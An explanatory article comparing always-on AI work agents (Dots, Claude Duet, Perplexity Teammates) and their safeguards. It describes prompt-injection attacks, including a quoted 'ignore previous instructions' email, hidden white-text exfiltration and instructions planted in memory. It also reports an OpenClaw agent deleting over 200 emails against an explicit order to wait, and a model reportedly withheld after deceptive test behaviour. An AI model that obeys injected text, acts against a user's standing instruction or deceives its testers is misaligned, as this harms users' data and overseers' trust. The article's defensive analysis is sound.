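# Perplexity Teammates, OpenAI Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet: how three always-on work agents compare

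## How an always-on work agent operates

Dots, Claude Duet and Teammates are AI agents that keep doing office work after the user closes the app. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched Dots on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, previewed Claude Duet on October 21, and Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched Teammates on November 4. OpenAI calls a single agent "a dot", and Perplexity calls one "a teammate". All three are built in much the same way.

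### The loop, and how much the model can read

An agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out using a tool (a web search, a calendar lookup, a command on a computer), and the model uses the result to choose the next action. The loop ends when the job is done or when something comes up that only the user can settle. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of submitting receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, assigns a category and submits the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the cap in the expense policy before trying again, even though no one scripted that step.

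Anthropic says any agent has four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment, which is where the agent runs and the files and sites it can reach. Without tools, the model in the example could read a receipt but not file it.

The model retains nothing between calls, so at every turn the harness has to send it the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job will fill it. Developers usually deal with this by replacing the older text with a summary, which frees space but loses detail, so they keep a complete record elsewhere. *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic's engineering article on its hosted service for running agents, distinguishes the session from the context window. The session is the stored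 transcript of messages and tool calls, while the window holds what the model is currently reading. The user sees a thread, which is one continuing conversation that can draw on many sessions.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one whose current behaviour depends on information it stored earlier, whether or not it "literally" runs every second. Most agents instead reset when a task ends. According to the survey, keeping records makes an agent's safety harder to establish. With an agent that resets, a developer needs to check only that the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised. An always-on agent can also act on a preference or permission stored months ago, and few systems re-examine those records before relying on them.

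Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents*, published on November 13, 2026, describes an agent that spends most of its time asleep, meaning that no model is running and no usage accrues. When an event wakes the agent, it begins a "run": it starts a session, goes through the ordinary agent loop and saves a record of what happened before going back to sleep. The guide places five parts around that loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Together they control when the agent wakes, what carries over from one run to the next and how the work reaches the user.

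### One job from start to finish

Suppose a dozen suppliers write to a furniture workshop's shared inbox. The owner gives an agent the standing job of watching for price changes, checking each one against what the supplier had agreed to, and drafting a reply. Late on a Tuesday, a timber merchant writes that birch plywood will go from $62 to $68 a sheet on January 1.

**The email starts the agent.** This requires an automation, which is a schedule or event that starts the agent without a message from the user. Without one, nothing would happen until the owner remembered to ask. Here, the mail service sends a notification whenever a message arrives. Anthropic's guide advises against letting that notification call the agent directly. If two suppliers wrote in the same minute, two competing runs would start, and if the server crashed at the wrong moment, the price change would be lost. An event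 inbox, which is separate from the email inbox, prevents both problems. In its simplest version, it consists of a list in a database, a handler that adds events to the list and a worker that takes them off. The list also tracks each event's status so that the worker can discard duplicates.

**A cloud computer starts up.** The owner's laptop is shut, so the agent runs on a virtual machine on the provider's servers, with its own files and often a browser. Without it, the merchant's email would wait until the laptop was opened. *Project Think*, an article by Cloudflare, which sells this kind of hosting, argues that a coding agent begins to look like infrastructure rather than a tool when it can keep running while the laptop sleeps. Letting idle agents hibernate can also lower the bill. Cloudflare's *long running agents* gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time.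 A conventional set-up keeps 10,000 machines running, but with hibernation only about 100 agents are active at any moment.

**The agent retrieves what it stored last week.** The new session starts blank, so the harness looks up persistent memory, which is information kept outside the model and given back to it in later sessions. It finds a note saying that the merchant agreed to hold the $62 price until March 31 and that the workshop buys about 140 sheets a month. Without the note, the agent would see a modest price rise and no reason to object. It could search old emails, but it wouldn't find the agreement there if the owner made it by phone and only mentioned it to the agent.

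An agent with a memory may still not keep the right information. Anthropic's engineers say the difficulty is having to decide what is worth remembering before knowing what comes next. A summary such as "merchant agreed to hold the price" omits the date, which is the detail that matters here. Ding and colleagues list this kind of loss among the ways stored information goes wrong. Another is that old notes outweigh new evidence because nothing marks them as expired. If the owner accepted a new price on Monday and nobody told the agent, it will confidently defend the old one. Ding and colleagues propose recording where each note came from and when, who may use it and for what, and how to undo whatever followed from it. They also find that researchers have worked far more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

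**It compares the figures.** To do so, the agent needs the price list in the workshop's shared drive, which it reads through a connector, an authorised link that lets it read from or act in another service. Without that link, the agent couldn't check the merchant's new price or its own note against the workshop's books. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. A well-designed connector also keeps passwords out of the model's context window, so the model can't be tricked into repeating them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet never directly sees the user's passwords or sign-in tokens. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reported a similar arrangement in June for the company's developer service. An extra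 $6 a sheet on 140 sheets a month comes to $840 a month, or $2,520 over the three months in which the old price should still hold.

**It drafts a reply and stops.** The draft reminds the merchant of the agreement and asks for confirmation that orders up to March 31 stay at $62. The agent doesn't send it yet because of an approval rule, which makes it stop and ask before certain actions. In Anthropic's Claude apps, each action can be always allowed, allowed only with approval, or blocked. The workshop's owner has allowed reading and required approval for sending. Without that rule, any mistake from the previous steps would go straight to the merchant under the workshop's name. The agent also needs an outbox, a channel that delivers the draft and the approval request to the owner's phone. Otherwise the owner wouldn't know a reply was waiting.

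The companies advertise similar scenes. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows a finished email to an investor and a question about whether to send it. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

It is hard to decide how often an agent should stop for approval. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, and approving a request without reading it gives no protection. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can instead show the whole plan at the start and let the user approve it once. Developers can also train the model to judge when a question is worth asking. Anthropic found that Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt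 it only slightly more often. An automatic reviewer can also do some of the checking. Duet passes its actions through a classifier, a second model that screens for steps the user didn't ask for, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise describes a separate check before a dot acts.

**It writes down where things stand.** Before going back to sleep, the agent saves a note that the merchant asked for $68, that a reply is waiting for approval and that the matter is open. The owner's approval on Wednesday morning is a new event and starts a new run. Without the note, that run would begin with a "yes" and no record of the question. The agent also needs the earlier context to interpret the merchant's answer, such as an email that reads "fine, but could we meet at $65?"

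### Three meanings of "always on"

The workshop's agent reacts to events. It could instead check the inbox on a timer, say once an hour. This is the simplest arrangement, and the only one that works with a source that sends no notifications, such as a supplier who changes prices on a website without announcing it. However, an email that arrives just after a check has to wait for the next one, and checks that find nothing are wasted. Duet's morning brief on the user's connected apps runs on this kind of timer.

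Event-driven agents respond faster than agents that run on a schedule and cost little while idle, but they miss anything that doesn't produce an event. The two designs overlap, because a timer can also be a source of events. Cloudflare's platform, for example, wakes an agent for an inbound email, a web request or a scheduled alarm.

Working for hours on an assigned job is harder for an agent than waking up. An agent asked to go through two years of invoices and prepare a negotiating position for each of a dozen suppliers would have to keep its place through hundreds of steps, catch its own errors, and handle invoices that would fill its context window many times over. ZenML's *Asynchronous Agents and Long-Horizon Task Execution at Scale* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that agents can work autonomously for more than 12 hours, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for models from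 2024. Part of the gain comes from having the system repeatedly check its own output. Such work has also become cheaper. Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and that the saving on typical work was 40%.

The software engineer Addy Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that running for a long time and persisting for a long time are separate properties, though they blur in practice. An agent can work for ten hours and then forget everything, while another can wake for half a minute a day, all year, and remember each supplier. Product descriptions seldom make this distinction. Sugue (2026) writes in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* that Perplexity's teammates take on roles "such as monitoring bug reports, tracking metrics or researching a market". Monitoring bug reports suits an agent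 that reacts to events, tracking metrics suits one that runs on a timer, and market research is an assigned job.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text hidden in an email, file or web page that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a command to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address, which a vulnerable model might do. This can happen because the model receives the user's instructions and the email as text in the same context window, and no marking reliably makes it treat only the user's instructions as commands.

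In the workshop, someone posing as a supplier could send an ordinary price notice with a hidden request, in white text on a white background, for the agent to reply with the terms every competitor has agreed to. The theft works only if the agent can read private data, read text from outsiders and send messages out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If any one of these is missing, the attacker has nothing worth stealing, no way to instruct the agent or no way to get the terms out. With only two, an attacker could still do other damage, such as corrupting the agent's figures.

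A work agent can't do the supplier job without all three. Requiring the owner to approve what the agent sends narrows the last one, provided the owner reads the draft and the rule covers every way data can leave. A calendar invitation can carry data to an outsider, and so can a web address if the agent writes the stolen text into it and then opens the page.

Memory makes the attack last longer. Suppose the hidden text only asks the agent to save a note saying that copies of all future replies should go to a certain address. The agent stores the note, the session ends, and weeks later the agent follows it during an ordinary run. Ding and colleagues stress that filtering the current prompt cannot fix this, because the instruction is already in memory and the email that planted it is no longer in the prompt.

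Anthropic trains its models to recognise prompt injections, monitors live traffic for attacks and hires outside testers to attempt them. For Duet, it added a classifier that checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. The company says that even combined, these safeguards don't guarantee protection, and it advises customers to consider which tools, data and permissions they give the agent. For the workshop, that would mean connecting the purchasing inbox and the price list but not the payroll folder, and letting the agent write only to addresses already on the supplier list.

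## January to September 2026: from single tasks to agents that keep running

The features of an always-on agent reached office workers one at a time. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic, Perplexity, OpenAI and Meta each released products with some of them. OpenClaw, an open-source project, showed early on what could go wrong.

### Claude Cowork and Dispatch

On January 12, Anthropic released Claude Cowork to Mac users on its Max plan as a research preview, an early version that it called unfinished. Cowork grew out of Claude Code, which customers had started using for work unrelated to programming. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026) argued that Claude Code had been a "general agent" all along. It could do almost anything that code or typed commands can do, but only for people who knew how to use a command line.

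As Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes it, a Cowork user gives Claude access to a folder on their computer and asks for a result, such as an expense spreadsheet made from screenshots. Claude makes a plan and reports its progress as it works, and the user can queue more tasks in the meantime. Claude can use only the folders it has been given access to, and it asks before taking significant actions. Anthropic still warned that Claude could delete files if told to, and that it might misread instructions. The company opened Cowork to Pro subscribers on January 16, to Team and Enterprise plans on January 23 and to Windows users on February 10.

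Each job in Cowork was separate. In mid-March, Anthropic added Dispatch, a single thread that never resets. The user sends a message from a phone, and Claude starts a Claude Code session for programming or a Cowork session for other work, then sends back the finished memo or table rather than a running commentary. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Dispatch also carries context from one task to the next and can run tasks on a schedule, such as checking email every morning. From March 23, Claude could also use the mouse and keyboard to work in apps that had no connector. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) says that this was slower than using a connector and that complex tasks sometimes needed a second try.

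All of this ran on the user's own computer, which had to stay awake with the Claude app open. According to Anthropic's documentation, an approval request that isn't answered within ten minutes counts as refused, and the task continues without that action. If the owner of the furniture workshop missed a request while spending fifteen minutes at the saw, the reply to the timber merchant would not be sent. Anthropic has since closed Dispatch to new users and points them to cloud sessions, which run on its servers and continue while the computer is off.

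### OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, also ran on people's own machines, but with much wider access. Users often ran it on a dedicated computer, typically a Mac mini, and gave it access to their files, accounts and settings. It spread quickly in early 2026, and OpenAI hired its creator in February. *How Anthropic is turning Claude into an ‘always-on’ agent* (Sawers, 2026) credits OpenClaw with showing how much a model could do with broad control of a computer. The article also lists the security problems that emerged: prompt injection, leaked credentials and flaws that let outsiders take control of the agent.

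The best-known accident involved no attacker. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox after it had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to," but it deleted more than 200 emails.

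Yue posted screenshots of the exchange, which Willison (2026) reproduced on February 23. They show the agent running one command after another while Yue asked what it was doing. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", would trash every email in the inbox from before February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

The most likely cause is compaction, the developers' term for summarising older text. Yue's main inbox was far larger than the test one. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the context window filled up, OpenClaw compressed the conversation and the instruction to wait was lost. Yue was less certain. When another user suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find beforehand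 but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

If compaction was the cause, weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle a larger one, because the small inbox may never have filled the window. More generally, the reliability of a standing instruction depends on where it is kept. Yue's was a sentence in the conversation, so it could be lost when the conversation was summarised. If the harness had sent it again at every turn, it would have survived the summary, although the model could still have disobeyed it. A permission setting that blocks deletion until the user approves is stronger than either, because an ordinary program enforces it regardless of what the model remembers.

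### Perplexity Computer

Perplexity launched Computer on February 25, while Yue's story was still in the news. Teammates, its November product, runs on it.

The user describes the result they want. A central model, the orchestrator, divides the work into tasks and subtasks and assigns each to a sub-agent. Techzine explains that the sub-agents run asynchronously, so one can draft a document while another is still collecting the data for it. If Computer runs into a problem, it creates more sub-agents to solve it.

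Perplexity's *What is Computer?* describes a request to research five competitors, compare their prices, make a slide deck and email it to the team. Computer searches the web for several competitors at once because the searches don't depend on each other. It puts the results in a comparison table, builds the slides from it and sends the deck through the user's Gmail account. The user does nothing between the request and the sent email, which Perplexity presents as an advantage. But a wrong price from the searches would also go to the whole team, unless the user had asked to see the deck first.

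Different models do different parts of the work. Computer had 19 of them at launch, and Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, reported what the main ones were for:

| Work | Model in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and coding | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) |
| Deep research | Gemini (Google) |
| Images | Nano Banana (Google) |
| Video | Veo 3.1 (Google) |
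| Quick, light tasks | Grok (xAI) |
| Recall over long texts and broad searches | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) |

Users can also assign a subtask to a particular model. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, compared the arrangement to hiring a team with varied strengths and told Goldman that "the orchestration is the product". The Decoder's *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system* called this a convenient argument for a company that builds on other firms' models, though not necessarily a wrong one. The arrangement makes Perplexity depend on its competitors, especially Anthropic, whose model did the planning and whose Duet now competes with Teammates. Srinivas said he wasn't worried about losing access, and that Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations.

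Computer runs each task in an isolated environment on Perplexity's servers, with its own file system and browser. Its memory carries over between sessions and devices and automatically stores the user's preferences. Hundreds of connectors link it to services such as Gmail, Slack, Notion and Salesforce. It can start work on a schedule or when something changes in the user's email, calendar, files or flight status. Perplexity meters usage in credits, and Computer draws on a monthly allowance of them.

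Srinivas's main argument against OpenClaw was that it lacked Computer's isolation. He said an agent with free access to someone's files, passwords and settings was comparable to malware because it could easily damage or expose data. Computer worked in a locked-down cloud environment and never had full control of a personal device. He also argued that Computer was easier to use, since even Perplexity's engineers had taken a long time to set up OpenClaw.

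The isolation protects the files on the user's own machine, but it would not have saved Yue's emails, which were in Gmail. A cloud agent with permission to delete messages there can delete them just as well as one on a Mac mini. Protection for connected accounts depends on the permissions the user grants and the approval rules.

### Computer's new models and its move to the Mac

Perplexity switched to newer models as their makers released them. It made Claude Opus 4.7 the default orchestrator in the spring. In June, the AI products newsletter writer Saladi reported that Perplexity was using Opus 4.8 for planning and GPT-5.5 for long-context work.

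Perplexity also brought Computer closer to the user's own files. On March 11, two weeks after launching Computer, it announced Personal Computer, which ForkLog described as running around the clock on a dedicated Mac mini and connecting to local apps and Perplexity's servers. It used the same hardware as many OpenClaw set-ups, but most of the AI processing stayed in the cloud. Only Max subscribers could use it at first. On May 7 Perplexity released a new Mac app and opened Personal Computer to Pro and Enterprise customers, as MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026) reported.

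Over the following months Perplexity moved some of the processing onto the user's machine. In late August it launched Portable Computer, a local agent for Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for running AI models. On September 1 it released Hybrid Compute for the Mac. Hybrid Compute tasks start in the cloud, a classifier on the Mac looks for sensitive information, and a local model handles the steps that involve it. MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* notes that Portable Computer instead starts locally and uses the cloud only with the user's permission.

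Perplexity released a local-first mode of Computer for the Mac on October 20. The model and the agent directing the work both run on the machine, even without an internet connection. *Perplexity's Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* (Hall, 2026) reported that Computer can use Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers with the user's permission. The model is either Qwen 3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, or PPLX Pro, Perplexity's further-trained version of Qwen. According to *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026), Perplexity recommends at least 36GB of memory, and Computer still needs the cloud to browse the web or reach online apps. Working locally keeps data private and saves credits, but the user gives up the frontier models, and the Mac has to be on, as it did with Dispatch.

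### Workspace agents and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI started with agents for teams, introducing workspace agents on April 22 as a research preview for business and education plans. They run in the cloud on Codex, the company's coding agent. One person builds an agent, and colleagues share it in ChatGPT or Slack. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a user describes a job the team does often, and ChatGPT helps set out the steps, connect the tools and test the result. One such agent pulls figures every Friday, draws the charts and sends out a report. Another answers employees' questions in Slack and files a ticket when it finds a new problem.

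These agents remember what they have learned, and their builders can require approval for steps such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. OpenAI made them generally available on May 21. A week later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes, it let them respond to relevant follow-up messages in a Slack thread without being mentioned again.

On July 9, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work with its GPT-5.6 model, bringing similar abilities to individual subscribers. ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours by breaking it into smaller steps. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that tasks in OpenAI's previous attempt, the Agent Mode of its Atlas web browser, tended to stop after a few minutes.

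With Scheduled Tasks, a user can have ChatGPT do something once, at set times or whenever a certain event occurs, or have it watch for changes. In one example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), ChatGPT updates a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. A feature called Auto-review has one of OpenAI's most advanced models check important actions in connected apps before ChatGPT takes them, mainly to prevent it from sharing sensitive information without authorisation.

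### Meta's Muse

Meta announced Muse on September 8, and the press later measured Dots and Duet against it. Muse is a personal agent, meant more for errands and private goals than for office work. Meta modelled it on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, but moved it from the user's machine to Meta's cloud, where each person's Muse has its own virtual machine with a browser. People talk to it in its app or on WhatsApp. Meta began rolling it out in the United States, free for most uses.

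A user can give Muse a goal instead of a task. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent makes a plan, keeps working on it after the user closes the app, and comes back when something changes or it needs approval. It also makes unprompted suggestions based on details it remembers. For example, it might turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, or propose a dinner-party menu and account for the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations.

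Meta also added a second agent, Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine but separately from Muse and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel asks the user when necessary, and Muse itself asks before sending an email or buying something. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* judged the design more considered than most launch-day promises about security. The design also addresses the apparent failure in Yue's case, because compressing Muse's conversation would not remove a check that Sentinel performs. Sentinel could still misjudge an action, because it is also an AI agent.

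### What the user still had to set up

By September, an agent could work for hours in the cloud, remember its user and start tasks by itself. But in the office products, a person still had to decide in advance what should start it and what it should do next. OpenAI's workspace agents follow a workflow that someone has described and tested. A Scheduled Task in ChatGPT Work needs a time, an event or something to watch, and Computer's triggers need conditions. Muse went further by acting on goals and offering ideas of its own, but Meta had built it to help one person in their own life rather than to fill a role in a company.

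In the furniture workshop, the owner could have used ChatGPT Work to check every supplier's price notice against the agreed terms, which is only one part of a purchasing assistant's job. Suppose the timber merchant emailed to say it would stop stocking birch plywood in March. An assistant responsible for purchasing would start looking for another supplier and ask how much plywood to buy before then. The price-checking task would find no new price in the email, and the owner would have to notice the problem and set up another task.

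## September 2026: OpenAI launches Dots

OpenAI announced Dots on September 29 at DevDay, its developer conference. A dot takes on a goal and keeps working towards it between conversations. If the furniture workshop's owner made a dot responsible for keeping birch plywood in stock, handling the merchant's email about dropping plywood in March would be part of its job, even though the email mentions no price. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that users can leave the individual steps to a dot, even while it is working on several other projects.

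### GPT-6 Astra, and the version OpenAI held back

Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI introduced the model on September 3, it claimed leading results in using computers and browsing the web, which make up much of a dot's work. It also called Astra the world's best-aligned model, roughly meaning the one most likely to act as people intend. Astra still came with extra monitoring, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The monitoring looks for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions and can pause or stop the conversation so the user can decide what to do.

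TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI had delayed the newer GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day earlier. Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils Dots After Halting GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI halted the newer model "after deceptive testing", presumably meaning that it had behaved deceptively in tests. OpenAI's release notes for the period don't mention GPT-6.1 Astra, so they neither support nor contradict Hunt's claim about deception.

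OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on the day it announced Dots, which has caused some confusion over model names. OpenAI sells several models in each generation under different names, and Sol and Astra are separate models. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) referred to a "GPT-6.1 Astra announcement" but linked to OpenAI's post about Sol. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol went to ChatGPT Work and Codex, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed in both on October 26. As of October 30, the notes listed no change to the model behind dots.

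If Hunt is right about the reason, it makes sense that OpenAI would keep such a model out of an always-on agent. Someone using a chatbot reads each answer as it arrives, but the workshop's owner would mostly have to rely on the dot's report that it had asked three other merchants for quotes. If it hadn't, the owner might not find out until the plywood ran out.

### How a dot takes on work

On the same day, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's automations so that changes in more connected apps could start them. The user describes what to follow and what ChatGPT should do with each match, such as summarising new posts in a channel. The user must still know in advance what to watch for. With a dot, the user instead sets a goal, connects the apps the dot needs and defines what it may do on its own.

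OpenAI's own teams use dots this way, according to Riley. When someone reports a bug in Slack, dots start investigating immediately. They also turn new designs into working apps while the staff concentrate on customer feedback. Both tasks suit an agent unusually well. A bug report arrives in writing, and the dot can run the code to see whether a fix works. A dot in charge of the workshop's purchasing would have no similar way to check whether a new merchant delivers on time.

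When a dot has no assignment, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. One early tester outside the company had forgotten to bill a publication, and his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. In the workshop, a dot might see that the hinge supplier's last three deliveries were late, check how many hinges the current orders need and suggest a second supplier.

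During proactive research, the dot has read-only access to the user's apps. It can search the inbox and the price list, but it can't send a message or change a file, so the worst result of a bad idea is an unwanted suggestion. This restriction also helps against prompt injection. If a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to forward the price list, the dot can't send it through the connected apps.

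The rule protects less against an injection that works through memory. If a dot can save notes while it researches, it could store a planted instruction and follow it in a later job where it is allowed to write.

### What a dot remembers

A dot learns its user's preferences from feedback. The Japanese version of the launch post, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot learns how the user thinks and what standard of work they expect. If the workshop's owner deletes the pleasantries from a few drafts, later drafts should leave them out.

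OpenAI has published less about how users can correct what a dot has learned. The entries on dots in its October release notes say that a dot keeps its memory when the user moves to text messages, but give no steps for viewing or deleting a memory. OpenAI's help-centre index, *ChatGPT*, lists a guide to setting up a dot and managing its tasks and controls, and a separate set of answers about what a dot can access and how it uses and protects information.

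OpenAI spells out such controls for another ChatGPT feature, Computer History. This optional feature of the Mac app records what the user does in selected apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it. OpenAI says that users can pause it, choose which apps and sites it covers, and inspect or delete individual items. A dot needs equally precise controls. If its note of the $62 plywood price goes out of date, the workshop's owner should be able to delete that note without erasing everything else the dot has learned about the suppliers.

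### A cloud computer and 4,000 apps

In *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, Keverenge (2026) reported that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. The dots look like colourful, fuzzy characters, and users can name them. Users can also open a dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. If a dot tells the workshop's owner that it is comparing five merchants, for example, the owner can look at the comparison.

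With permission, a dot can also work directly on the user's laptop. It could then reach files that aren't in any connected app, such as cutting diagrams saved on the workshop's desktop, but it could also damage them by mistake. Keeping the work on the cloud computer protects the laptop but, as with Perplexity Computer, doesn't protect connected accounts.

OpenAI's plugins can connect dots to more than 4,000 apps, but each dot can use only the apps its user has connected. OpenAI added more apps after the launch, including iCloud Mail and Calendar on October 27. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), company administrators have been able to make a plugin available, install it or disable it for each role in the organisation since October 8. A company could therefore let only its buyers use the accounting plugin.

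### One dot in several places

A user creates a dot in the ChatGPT desktop app or in a browser on a computer. They can then message or call it in ChatGPT on a computer or phone, or reach it in Slack and Microsoft Teams. The dot sends the user questions and progress updates.

OpenAI says that a dot keeps its context as it moves between apps. In the example Riley reports, someone starts a project in ChatGPT and hands it to a team in Slack without explaining it again. For Slack and Teams, the evidence is OpenAI's description of the product, not a test. OpenAI is more specific about text messages, where it says a dot uses the same memory and plugins as in the ChatGPT app.

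Context that carries over can also reach the wrong people. A dot that has helped the workshop's owner calculate profit margins might mention them in a Slack channel that includes a supplier's sales representative. OpenAI's checks on sharing information, described below, are supposed to prevent this, but the dot still has to recognise who is in the channel and what they are allowed to know.

Slack and Teams users may also confuse a dot with @ChatGPT, a separate assistant that OpenAI introduced for Enterprise customers on the same day. A whole organisation shares @ChatGPT. Administrators write its instructions and connect it to the company's tools, and employees mention it in a channel to ask a question or have a discussion summarised.

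**OpenAI added texting a month after the launch.** On October 28, it began rolling out a beta to Pro users in the United States. Texting works through iMessage on iPhones and through RCS, a newer standard for text messages, on Android. Users turn it on from the dot's profile in ChatGPT. A dot can text first when it has an update that may matter to the user.

OpenAI says that a dot can exchange texts only with its own user, so a stranger can't text it a prompt injection. It also says the feature doesn't give the dot or OpenAI access to the user's other conversations. The messages pass through Linq, an outside messaging provider, and OpenAI says it has tested the connection extensively with its own models and with outside security firms.

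**As far as OpenAI's announcements show, users can't yet have more than one dot.** *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported at launch that users would soon be able to control more than one. The release notes up to October 30 contain no such feature, and OpenAI's announcement of December 2 still refers to "your dot". OpenAI added switching between two ChatGPT accounts to its phone apps on October 30, but each account keeps its own memory and subscription, so switching doesn't give one subscriber several dots.

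Separate dots would help with security as well as speed. The workshop's owner could give one dot the purchasing inbox and another the family calendar, so that a malicious email to the first couldn't reach anything the second held. With a single dot, the user can only get that separation by leaving some apps unconnected.

### What a dot may do without asking

OpenAI mainly distinguishes between preparing work, which a dot can do without asking, and dealing with outsiders, which needs the user's approval. In the forgotten invoice example, the dot searched the tester's records, worked out that a bill was missing and wrote the invoice without asking. It stopped before sending the invoice because it would have gone to a client. Investigating a bug in Slack similarly needs no approval at each step, while the price-match refund in OpenAI's television example starts only after the user agrees.

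The user's settings first determine what a dot may do on its own. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must also pass auto-review, a check OpenAI already used in ChatGPT Work. Auto-review doesn't depend on the user, so it still applies when the user has given the dot broad permission or has stopped reading approval requests carefully. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. Even so, OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

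Suppose the workshop's dot wants to order 140 sheets of plywood from a new merchant. It can compare prices and read the delivery terms without interrupting anyone. Auto-review might catch an order going to the wrong company. It is less likely to catch an order for 140 sheets when the workshop needs only 40 that month, because the order looks normal and only the owner knows that a large job fell through. To catch that mistake, the owner has to read the approval request, and the request has to show the quantity.

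OpenAI added a stricter procedure for payments around the middle of November. The user saves a card in ChatGPT's Wallet. Before the dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. According to OpenAI (2026), Wallet then supplies a substitute payment credential, so neither the dot nor the merchant receives the real card number. OpenAI began rolling out the feature to adult Pro subscribers in the United States who have an eligible American card.

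Wallet makes it hard for a dot to spend money the user hasn't approved, but it can't guarantee that the purchase goes through. Some websites don't accept orders from agents. Approving a payment also doesn't confirm an order, so OpenAI advises users to look for the merchant's own confirmation.

Much everyday work involves more than reading information but doesn't involve a payment. In December OpenAI gave the example of a dot that notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. Moving two names on a draft rota is harmless, but a message to twenty volunteers can't be undone. An organiser who wants to see the new rota before volunteers are messaged would do well to say so in the dot's permissions.

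### Specialist dots for organisations

At the launch, OpenAI also previewed specialist dots, which work for an organisation rather than one person. The organisation gives each dot its own identity and credentials, and one defined job. OpenAI tested them internally on jobs including procurement and invoice processing. Customers start with a small pilot in which OpenAI's engineers help decide what each dot is responsible for.

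| | Personal dot | Specialist dot | @ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The user | The employer, with OpenAI's engineers during the pilot | The organisation's administrators |
| Whose access it uses | The user's connected apps | Its own identity and credentials | Accounts the administrators connect |
| What it does | Whatever goals the user gives it, and suggestions of its own | One defined job | Questions, summaries and drafts for colleagues |
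| Status on September 29, 2026 | Gradual rollout | Preview, with customer pilots | Available to Enterprise customers |

If a company's buyer runs purchasing through a personal dot, the work depends on the buyer's accounts and stops when the buyer leaves. A specialist dot has its own identity, so it would carry on. The company could also give it access only to purchase orders, whereas a personal dot may be able to read everything its user has connected. The specialist dot's actions should also be easier to trace, because they happen under its own name and not an employee's.

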